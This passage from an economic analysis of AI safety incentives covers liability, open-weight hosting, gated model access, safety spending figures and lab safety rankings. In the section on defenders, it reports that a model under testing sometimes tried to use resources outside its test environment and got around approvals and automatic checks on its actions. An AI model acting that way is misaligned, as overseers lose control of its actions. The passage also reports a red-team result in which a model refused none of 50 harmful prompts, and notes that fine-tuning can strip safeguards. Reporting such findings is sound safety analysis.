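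If a court only moves part of clients' existing liability for accidents to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody's investment in safety changes. Adding new liability to what clients already bear usually increases investment, if the accidents are preventable.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a weak standard is worse than having no standard. This model also has a general-purpose developer who moves first and a specialist who adapts the technology, but the two divide the revenue in fixed shares. Each decides how much to improve the product's performance and safety.

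Suppose that without regulation the developer brings the model to a safety level of 6 and the specialist raises it to 10. If the developer had stopped at 3, the specialist would have gone only to 7, and both would have lost sales. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 9. The developer can stop at 3, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The product ends up at 9, which satisfies the law but is less safe than the 10 it reached without regulation.

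Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak standard has this effect whenever costs rise with the square of effort and both safety and performance would be worth some investment without regulation. The effect occurs only when the standard is no higher than the level the market would have reached anyway, and never when the regulator targets the developer alone. Suitable standards for both companies can make the product safer and raise both companies' profits, because each can invest more without worrying that the other will do less.

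The two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about the specialist's costs. In Tsoy's model, each unit of safety data costs the same, so clients reach the same target wherever the provider stops. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the specialist's costs rise as it does more of the work, so a poor start leads to a less safe product. The second assumption seems more realistic for faults that clients can't easily correct, such as a tendency to deceive, because most clients only rent access to the AI model. A regulator who is unsure which model applies would do better to include the lab in the rules.

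Neither model covers catastrophes. Tsoy explicitly limits the analysis to everyday errors, which decline predictably as a lab collects more data, and assumes that regulators can enforce their standards perfectly. The provider earns money from safety because its clients pay for accidents, but they have little reason to pay more to protect strangers from a catastrophe.

### The same model from different sellers

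When a lab publishes its weights, whoever hosts the model decides on the safeguards around it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) studied open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, which many hosts sell under the same names. In its sample, which didn't cover the whole market, hosts differed in their prices, filters and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save computing power). The study concluded that customers can't tell from a model's name alone what service they will get. A host that changes the precision is also no longer selling exactly the model that the developer tested.

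Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. The model refused none of them, so any protection had to come from whoever sold inference on it.

| Source of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 | Safeguards beyond the model's own training |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | Filters that removed answers on politically sensitive subjects in China |
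| Microsoft's Azure | A content filter that was on by default, though customers could turn it off |
| Amazon's Bedrock | Optional filters, which Amazon recommended and sold separately |
| Perplexity, a search company | A retrained version that answered questions about Chinese politics |
| Downloaded weights | None |

Microsoft was stricter with OpenAI's models, requiring customers to get its approval before turning the models' filters off completely. OpenAI could negotiate over how Microsoft sold its models, and Microsoft, as an investor, had an interest in OpenAI's reputation. A developer that gives its weights away has no comparable influence over the companies that host its models.

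Selling filters separately discourages customers from using them. In late 2024, Amazon charged 15 cents to check a million characters for harmful content, or roughly 60 cents per million tokens. Many hosts then sold open-weight models for less than a dollar per million tokens, so a customer might have had to pay nearly as much for the filter as for the model. Yet Anthropic's later results suggest that running a filter can add only around 1% to the operator's cost of serving a model.

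Cloud companies have less reason to dislike the overhead when a lab pays them for the compute. In the earlier example, a lab with $100 of sales buys $18 of compute instead of $15, and the extra $3 is revenue for the cloud company. In a shortage, the cloud company gains nothing from the overhead, because it could have sold the same chips to someone else.

Much of the technology for supervising inference already exists. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and found that 15 rely on technology that major providers already use commercially. But these methods work only if the host cooperates and the user isn't especially skilled. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, can remove safeguards inside the model, though filters that the host runs separately can survive it. Checking customers' identities is also harder for inference than for training, because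 the host deals with huge numbers of small automated requests rather than a few customers renting thousands of chips.

Developers could lower hosts' filtering costs by publishing filters along with their weights. Meta has released its Llama Guard series since 2023, and OpenAI published a similar safety model in October 2025. A host that uses one avoids most of the development cost, but it still has to pay for the extra compute and risks losing customers who dislike refusals. People who want to misuse the model can also choose a host without filters.

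## When profit comes from gated access

A lab that sells a model only to customers it has vetted gives up most of the market. It may still profit by charging those customers more or by selling abilities that it would otherwise have to switch off. In the best-documented case, Anthropic has sold one underlying model under two names since June 2026. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while only approved customers can use Mythos, which has fewer.

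### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

The first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, had no public version. It was unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software, a skill that helps people both fix systems and break into them. According to a report relayed by Fortune (2026), Anthropic had privately warned senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks significantly more likely that year.

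In April 2026, Anthropic therefore offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that build or defend important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits. That is $2 million for each of about 50 participants, enough for 16 billion output tokens at the list price, so gated access may have earned Anthropic very little in its first months.

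Two months later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and announced about 150 more members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) listed power, water, healthcare and communications companies among them, and cited a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. US export controls then forced it to withdraw Mythos 5 temporarily, and it restored access only to a set of US organisations, with the government's approval.

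| Date (2026) | Gated model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, input / output | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, about 200 by June | $25 / $125 | None |
| June | Mythos 5 | A small group of security and infrastructure organisations | $10 / $50 | Fable 5, same price |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted US organisations, at first | $10 / $50 (Fable's price) | Fable 5.1 |
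| November | Mythos 5.2 | Anyone who passes verification | $8 / $40 | Fable 5.2, same price |

Most Fable customers lose little by not having Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable usually passes flagged cybersecurity questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. On a test of scientific research tasks, these safeguards lowered Fable 5.2's score to 74.6%, compared with 75.3% for Mythos.

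The difference matters much more to specialists. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable has been allowed to look for vulnerabilities since September, but still hands over requests to write exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in), scan compiled programs, or do penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems. Fable also hands over research and development in the life sciences. A penetration tester who buys Fable therefore gets Opus for their most important work. On one cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, while Opus 5.5, which is newer than either of Fable's substitutes, scored 67.6% even without safeguards.

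### Who gets through the gate

Security professionals apply through a programme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes in detail.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
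| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Time to a decision | Two days | Two weeks, often longer | No target |

An individual needs a paid plan and government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its registration number and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show an industry accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews every Specialized application with the US government.

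Customers have to meet security standards too. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier requires phishing-resistant login and bans long-lived access keys. The higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Customers pay for these measures, so part of the cost of keeping Mythos away from criminals does not appear in Anthropic's accounts.

Approval covers work on the customer's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use Mythos for clients, who may receive finished reports but can't query the model themselves. Some uses, such as extortion and election interference, are forbidden in every tier.

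The 30-day storage rule described earlier applies to Mythos too, and Anthropic's staff may review conversations that automatic monitors flag. Customers who already had an exemption can keep it, which weakens oversight of their use. Under the planned replacement, businesses will hold the data in cloud storage they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. That protects their secrets better, but it also means that a dishonest employee's own company will be the first to judge their conduct.

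Biologists have a separate programme. In August, Anthropic was still building it with the US government and limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. By September, it had enrolled the first participants. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a similar scheme modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. Universities and institutes would vouch for their researchers, software would compare the model's outputs with known dangerous sequences, and monitors would look for behaviour that didn't fit a person's declared research. Having institutions do much of the vetting would lower the lab's costs but exclude scientists without one.

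### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model with high cybersecurity capability. By June it was vetting researchers and organisations for access to models that could speed up their defensive work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). It now sells security tools called Daybreak, including one that scans code continuously and drafts repairs and another that supports authorised attacks. An organisation can apply once for both OpenAI's developer platform and ChatGPT, while governments apply separately.

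Google has limited some specialised systems to selected users. In April 2025 it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, free to selected organisations for research. It also opened its AI co-scientist to research groups through a "trusted tester" programme. Both were research previews, so they are weak evidence of what Google would charge for a gated model or how strictly it would vet paying customers.

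### Selling two versions of one product

Companies have long sold weakened versions of their products to charge different customers different prices. The economists Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee called these "damaged goods" in 1996. One of their examples was a cheap IBM laser printer that was nearly identical to the standard one, but that IBM had made print at half the speed.

Suppose a lab has 100 customers. Ten are security teams that would pay $100 for the full model but only $40 for a version with safeguards. The other 90 would pay $50 for the full model and $48 for that version, because the safeguards rarely affect them.

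| What the lab sells | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Full model to security teams only, at $100 | $1,000 |
| Safeguarded model to the public and full model to security teams, both at $48 | $4,800 |
| Full model to everyone, at $50 | $5,000 |
| Safeguarded model to the public at $48, full model to security teams at $100 | $5,320 |

An ordinary software company would choose the last row, but Anthropic's prices look like the second row. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same price for Mythos as for Fable, and verification is free, according to Reclaim Security, a vendor that has passed it. But Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much in April as Mythos 5 did in June.

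By the test for gated access set out at the start, Anthropic therefore earns no visible premium per token from exclusivity. Gated access probably helps its profits indirectly, by letting it keep security teams and drug developers as customers. They would find Fable useless for their main work, and they may also buy a lot of ordinary coding help from Anthropic.

IBM could separate its printer customers by price, since only people in a hurry would pay for speed. A lab that gates access has to sort buyers by who they are and what they do, because a high price would still let in the worst customers. A criminal gang, for example, might pay more than any hospital for a model that breaks into banks.

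### When a lab prefers the gate

Suppose a lab could earn $4 billion by releasing its full model to everyone, with $3 billion of expected harm from misuse. Selling it only to vetted customers would earn $1.5 billion and cause $0.1 billion of expected harm. If the lab had to pay for all the harm, it would restrict access, because that would leave it $1.4 billion instead of $1 billion. If it paid for only a third of the harm, it would release the model to everyone, because that would leave it $3 billion instead of about $1.5 billion.

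With these figures, a lab prefers gated access only if it pays for more than about 86% of the harm. Few labs would pay that much, since victims often can't trace an attack to a particular model and limited liability caps what the owners can lose. Chakravorti (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. Nearly 30% of the filing deals with risks, but it treats them as possible losses for shareholders and not as harm to everyone else.

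A safeguarded public version changes the choice. Suppose that selling both versions would earn $3.8 billion and cause $0.3 billion of harm.

| Release | Earnings ($bn) | Expected harm ($bn) | Left if the lab pays for all harm ($bn) | Left if it pays for a third ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model to everyone | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Full model to vetted customers only | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
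| Safeguarded model to everyone, full model to vetted customers | 3.8 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The lab now prefers the safer course if it pays for at least 8% of the harm. Good safeguards do more than gated access to make the safer course worthwhile, because they let the lab keep most of its sales. But if refusals and storage rules drove away enough customers to cut earnings to $3.0 billion, the lab that pays for a third of the harm would go back to open release. Anthropic's efforts to make Fable refuse fewer harmless requests therefore also make it cheaper for the company to keep its safeguards.

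### Why gated customers might reward safety

A gated model has few buyers, so the lab would notice losing any one of them. If 200 organisations paid a total of $1.5 billion a year, each would pay $7.5 million on average. Many of these customers employ security specialists who can read a technical report and question the lab about it, so they are more likely than the public to notice poor quality. They also have a lot to lose if the lab is careless. For example, a bank that uses Mythos to search its own software for vulnerabilities gives Anthropic a record of flaws the bank hasn't yet fixed.

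A lab that profits from gated access has a financial reason to prevent theft of its model's weights. If someone stole and published them, people could use the model without the lab's approval. For a gated business worth $10 billion, cutting the yearly chance of such a theft from 5% to 2% would be worth $300 million a year. This incentive is weaker if rivals will soon match the model, and absent if the lab gives its weights away.

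Customers with gated access will pay for secure systems, careful handling of their data and competent vetting of everyone else who gets access. They probably won't press for more refusals, because they joined the programme to get fewer. They also have little reason to ask whether the model would deceive the people who trained it, unless the deception could damage their own systems. Profit from gated access therefore seems to give labs a stronger incentive to invest in security and monitoring than in alignment research.

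### Scarcity and vetting

Critics can reasonably suspect that restricting access is partly a sales tactic. Calling a model too dangerous for the public attracts a lot of attention to it, and Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Reclaim Security uses its acceptance into the verification programme in its marketing. Anthropic also released the public version less than three months after the preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

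Anthropic replies that it used the interval to build Fable's safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company made them deliberately broad so that it could release the model quickly as well as safely. Anthropic's later conduct supports this reply more than its explanations do. A company that profited from scarcity would restrict access and keep the price high, but Anthropic went from about 50 organisations to open applications in six months, and by November it had cut the price of Mythos by 68%. Still, the publicity in April may have helped to sell Fable in June, and the company could have had both safety and commercial motives.

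Vetting may also favour applicants with money. Most of the launch partners were huge companies. An in-house team that wants Red Team Access must point to evidence such as a recognised security certificate, the security section of an annual report, or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. A town's water utility may have none of these, though it can instead cite a legal security obligation that applies to its sector.

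Anthropic has answered this objection with credits and with access to its lowest tier. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for people who repair open-source software, which often has no paying owner. Volunteers who maintain such software can apply for Defense Access, the lowest tier, on an ordinary subscription. That access helps most with defensive work, since individuals can't apply for the tiers that allow attacks.

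Nationality has been a bigger barrier to access than cost. For a while only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic said in October that it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. A hospital in Nairobi might meet every technical requirement and still have to wait for a decision from the US government.

### Defenders on the outside

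A gate keeps out some defenders as well as attackers. Suppose open release would let defenders prevent $1 billion of damage from other attacks, while the gate would let them prevent only $0.4 billion. Adding those benefits to the first example makes open release worth $2.0 billion and the gate $1.8 billion, even after counting all the harm. A small change in what outsiders could have done with the model can therefore reverse which option is worth more.

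Outsiders share some of the benefits. When a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in Linux, everyone who installs the update is safer. But software that a small company wrote for itself goes unrepaired unless the company can find the flaws itself. Anthropic therefore offers Mythos indirectly. Its enterprise customers can have Mythos scan their code and suggest repairs without controlling the model, and it has worked with security vendors to build Mythos into tools that defenders already use. Fable is allowed to search for vulnerabilities, which also helps.

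Gated access also gives defenders only limited time. Epoch AI's estimate, mentioned earlier, put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could download a comparable model by about November 2026. Gating is easiest to justify if vetted defenders repair the most important systems before then, and hardest to justify if most of the vulnerable systems belong to people without access.

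Vetting customers does not stop an employee from stealing the weights or a model from acting against its instructions. Anthropic treats these as separate problems and tests for some of them. It found that Mythos 5.1 was much less likely than Mythos 5 to try to use resources outside its test environment when given an impossible task, but that it could still sometimes get around approvals and the automatic checks on its actions. The model has these faults whether the lab has 200 customers or 200 million, though with 200, fewer people will come across them by chance.

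### The Pentagon's terms

Governments suit a gated model because they can prove who they are and they care about security, but they may want fewer restrictions than the lab does. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and they later fell out over its terms, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

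When Anthropic refused to give way, the Trump administration declared it a supply-chain risk in February 2026. The Pentagon used two legal powers, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation on 27 August (Weinger 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed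 and was considering further review.

The appeals court's reasoning applies beyond this contract. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing military functions. A lab that gates a model has to keep some control over it after the sale, through filters, monitoring and the power to withdraw access, and a military customer sees that control itself as a danger.

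The $200 million contract was small for Anthropic, which took in that much about every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. The designation could cost much more than the contract, because it also stops defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work and might frighten other customers. There is no separate published figure for those losses, but Anthropic's fast growth through the first half of the year suggests they were bearable.

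A lab that earned most of its revenue from gated sales would have found it harder to refuse the Pentagon. In a gated business earning $1.5 billion a year, a customer paying $200 million would account for 13% of sales. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, having given Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025. A few powerful customers can therefore push a lab towards safety or away from it, depending on what they want to buy.

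The government remained Anthropic's partner. It helped design the biology programme and reviews applicants for the highest security tier. Two months after the appeals ruling, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to American public-sector security teams on Amazon's cloud for government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026). The government can label the company a risk and also helps decide whom it may sell to, so Anthropic has some reason to please it even in disputes unrelated to defence. However, Anthropic also said in October that it takes extra care with applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

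### Models that no customer can buy

A lab can keep its strongest model for its own staff and benefit from using it without selling access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), before their release both models helped the company's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

Whether a lab profits from keeping a model to itself depends largely on how much computing power it has. Suppose it could earn $4 billion by selling the model for a year, or use the same chips to make its research 20% faster. Over the year, the faster research would add 2.4 months to its lead. If each month of lead is worth $2 billion, as in the earlier example, that is $4.8 billion, and the lab should keep the model to itself. If it had enough chips to do both, holding the model back would forgo $4 billion.

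Fear of copying also gives labs a reason to keep models internal, since rivals can learn from a released model's answers, which is called distillation. A model used only inside the lab doesn't need defences against this. Anthropic strengthened those defences in Fable 5.1, partly because people who copy a model's abilities can release them without its safeguards.

A lab may keep a model internal for reasons unrelated to safety, and outsiders would see the same decision either way. When Anthropic paused general releases in November 2026, it cited weak filters against misuse, which fits the history of Mythos, but a company that wanted to save chips for research could have made the same announcement.

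Using a model only inside the lab removes most of the danger from criminals and strangers, but it also means no customers can notice a fault, compare the model with a rival's or take their business elsewhere. The prospect of losing future profits therefore no longer gives the lab a reason to handle that model responsibly. Staff may also give the model access to the lab's own code and computers, where a mistake could do the most damage.

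OpenAI's monitoring of its own research addresses this danger. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research, which briefly restricts its own staff's access. Both measures depend on the lab policing itself. Anthropic has said it will admit outside evaluators. If they can test the internal models and publish what they find, they could supply some of the scrutiny that customers normally provide.

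## Comparing what labs spend on safety and how they behave

No law or accounting rule requires a lab to report what it spends on safety. The few published figures measure different things, and most come from the labs themselves.

### Shares of computing power

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier lab that has published a recent figure for the share of its research compute that goes to safety. It published the figure on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July.

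Anthropic's figure of 6% of research compute for safety uses a narrow definition. It excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). If another 10% of research compute served both purposes, counting that work would raise the figure to 16%. Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety may make up a larger share of the effort than of the compute.

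The two news reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures, so only the 6% figure is clear enough to use. IT之家 described the 12% as safety's share of the research that AI itself carries out, while EconoTimes described it as the share of all research compute that goes to AI-driven research.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $6.55 billion on compute that did not serve customers. If the July week was typical, safety research used about $390 million of that, or 2.4% of revenue. But a single week may not be typical, because one large training run would lower the safety share while it ran.

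Some outside researchers want labs to devote much more of their compute to safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that regulators could reserve 70% of a lab's compute for serving customers and 25% for safety research that outsiders can inspect. By comparison, the 6% of research compute that Anthropic devotes to safety is at most about 4.4% of its total compute.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "Superalignment" team that would work out how to control AI much more capable than people. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned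 down the team's requests for compute and never gave it anything close to 20%.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the promise would have quickly lost value because it covered only compute secured by mid-2023. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute a year, gives 20 of them to safety, and then triples its total every year. After three years, those 20 units are 0.7% of the total.

### Counting people

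In spring 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, sent nine AI companies a survey that asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. Five answered the survey, but only China's Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as filters and jailbreak prevention. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not give their sizes.

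*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, an outside study, counted 620 full-time technical safety researchers worldwide, including 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure looks low because the company listed eight areas of safety research in its survey answer, which would leave about two people for each.

| Lab | Figure | What it measures | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
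| Anthropic | 6% | Research compute used for safety alone, one week in July 2026 | The company |
| OpenAI | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, to be used over four years | A promise it did not keep, according to *Fortune* |
| OpenAI | About 20% | Extra compute for monitoring, relative to the inference monitored | The company |
| Google DeepMind | 30 people | Technical safety researchers, 2025 | Outside count |
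| OpenAI | 15 people | Technical safety researchers, 2025 | Outside count |
| xAI | 2 or 3 people | Grok's safety team for most of 2025 | Internal documents seen by *The Washington Post* |
| Z.ai | 10 or more people | Product safety staff, 2026 | The company |

No two labs in this table have figures on the same basis, except for the outside count of researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Anthropic has also published some figures on how closely it watches its own AI agents. IT之家 reports that automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and pass the 50 most serious, or about one in 2,000, to staff. The monitors may sort cases well, or Anthropic may have too few reviewers, and the figures don't show which.

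### How the safety index works

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for AI that could match or surpass people), governance, and information sharing. Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June from published documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and the survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best.

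The experts graded companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each area. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six area scores, so sharing information counts as much as having a plan to prevent a catastrophe.

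Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the institute's own activities. They record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. But the companies stay in the same order if information sharing is left out entirely. Recalculating from the published letter grades then gives Anthropic 2.4, OpenAI 2.0, Google DeepMind 1.8 and Meta 1.0.

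The leaders' grades are closer together on the most serious risks. For existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

### Grades and profit sources side by side

The next table lists each company's scores beside its main sources of profit. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). A dash means no figure is available, and the profit sources of the Chinese companies are rough guesses.

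| Company | Main profit sources | Safety share of research compute | Safety staff | Score, winter 2025 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Quality | 6% | – | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Distribution, some quality | – | 15 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Distribution, inference, some quality | – | 30 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Distribution | – | – | 1.10 | 1.32 |
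| Z.ai | – | – | 10+ | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Inference | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Inference, some distribution | – | 2–3 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Inference | – | – | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Inference | – | – | – | – |

Among the five American labs in the index, those that depend more on model quality score higher. Anthropic depends on it most and scores highest. OpenAI and Alphabet, which depend on it to some extent, come next, followed by Meta and xAI, which depend on it little.

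This could easily be luck. If profit sources had nothing to do with the scores, five labs sorted into these three groups would still line up perfectly one time in 30. Quality is also only one of three profit sources that could have shown a pattern, and each could have been linked to either high or low scores. The chance that at least one of these six patterns would appear by accident is as high as 37%. Adding the Chinese companies and France's Mistral to the comparison hardly helps, because they differ from the American labs in many other ways.

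A lab's profits and its safety work could also be linked because both depend on how capable its model is. The lab with the most capable model has the most dangerous abilities to test for and the most reason to write a policy about them.

Anthropic led five of the six areas, but OpenAI narrowly led in risk assessment, which includes testing before release. This fits the earlier argument about delay costs, since a lab that depends on quality would be expected to do relatively less of this work. However, all three leading labs received a C+ in risk assessment, so the difference is tiny.

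### Why published documents favour some labs

The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. Its example is spending on the protection of model weights, which the index cannot grade because companies rarely publish it. Two labs that do the same work in private can therefore receive different grades.

Labs that sell to businesses have a commercial reason to publish safety documents. Before a bank buys an AI service, its risk and legal departments want to see test results, security policies and a plan for incidents. Suppose preparing these documents costs $5 million a year. A lab with 1,000 business customers who each pay $1 million a year would recover the cost if the documents kept six of them from leaving, assuming an 85% gross margin. A social network funded by advertising would get almost nothing back, since few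 of its users read such documents.

Once a lab has these documents, it can use them to improve its grade at no extra cost. Anthropic, for example, answered several questions in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* with links to system cards (its reports on each model's tests) and other pages it had already published. The same buyers can also use the grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) discusses them as a matter of vendor governance and warns that they don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

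Mistral doesn't fit this explanation well. It sells mainly to businesses and governments, yet it came last and had published no full safety framework. Business customers may give labs a reason to publish safety documents, but they evidently don't force every supplier to do so. Customers who buy a less capable model may ask fewer questions about catastrophic risks.

### Founders and their beliefs

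Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because of disagreements over safety. The company published its first policy for managing dangerous abilities in September 2023, when its revenue for the year was only $41 million. The large profits from model quality came later, so they can't have caused the decision to publish it, although the founders may have expected them.

Founders' beliefs may have helped determine where their labs' profits come from. A founder who thinks open release is dangerous will keep a model's weights private, which lets the lab charge for having the best model. In that case, the profit source and the safety spending both result from the founder's beliefs, and changing the profit source alone might not improve safety.

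Reviewers found that the leaders of Mistral, which was at the bottom of the index, consistently played down the risks of frontier AI. However, a founder's concern about these risks doesn't guarantee a good grade. Elon Musk has warned publicly about AI since at least 2014, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

### Pressure from staff

AI researchers are scarce and can change jobs easily, so a lab that ignores their concerns may lose them. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter asking the US government to support ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mint Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter and that more than 1,300 people eventually signed.

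*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the original list, shows that 267 of the first signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, perhaps because they feared their employers' reaction. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee, and thought this undermined an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy.

The pressure staff can put on a lab depends partly on how the lab makes its profits. A lab that profits from having the best model needs top researchers more than a company that profits from advertising or renting out chips, so its researchers have more influence. If they care about safety, that influence would lead the lab to spend more on it even if customers never asked for it. But senior researchers can still lose an argument over compute and have little choice but to leave, as Leike did at OpenAI.

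### Who controls the votes

Owners who can't be outvoted are free to give up profit for safety. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects a majority of the company's board, and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. At the other labs' parent companies, founders hold most of the voting power: Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, and Musk at SpaceX.

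Freedom from outside shareholders' control does not guarantee a good governance grade. Meta and xAI have that freedom but received a D+ and an F, compared with a B for Anthropic and a C for OpenAI. Voting power lets founders act on their own beliefs, so it probably makes those beliefs matter more without pushing every lab in the same direction.

Formal structures also matter less if executives can override them. Reviewers urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

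Ownership also makes safety spending harder to compare. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its foundation had committed $25 billion to curing disease and making society more resilient to AI, with at least $1 billion to follow within a year of March 2026. Some of this money will pay for independent testing and safety research. It is outside the lab's budget but not entirely separate from it, so a comparison would need a rule for counting it.

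### Size, regulation and public image

Company size explains little of the difference in safety scores. Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba have far more revenue than Anthropic and OpenAI, but all three score lower. Some small companies, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, score lower still. They may find the fixed cost of testing and documentation harder to afford, but that doesn't explain the lower score of a company as rich as Meta.

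Regulation explains when labs changed their safety frameworks better than it explains why labs differ. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated frameworks as deadlines under American and European laws approached. Yet Anthropic and xAI are subject to largely the same rules and received very different grades. Mistral is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI laws, and came last. The reviewers thought the grades of two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, reflected government rules more than the companies' own initiative.

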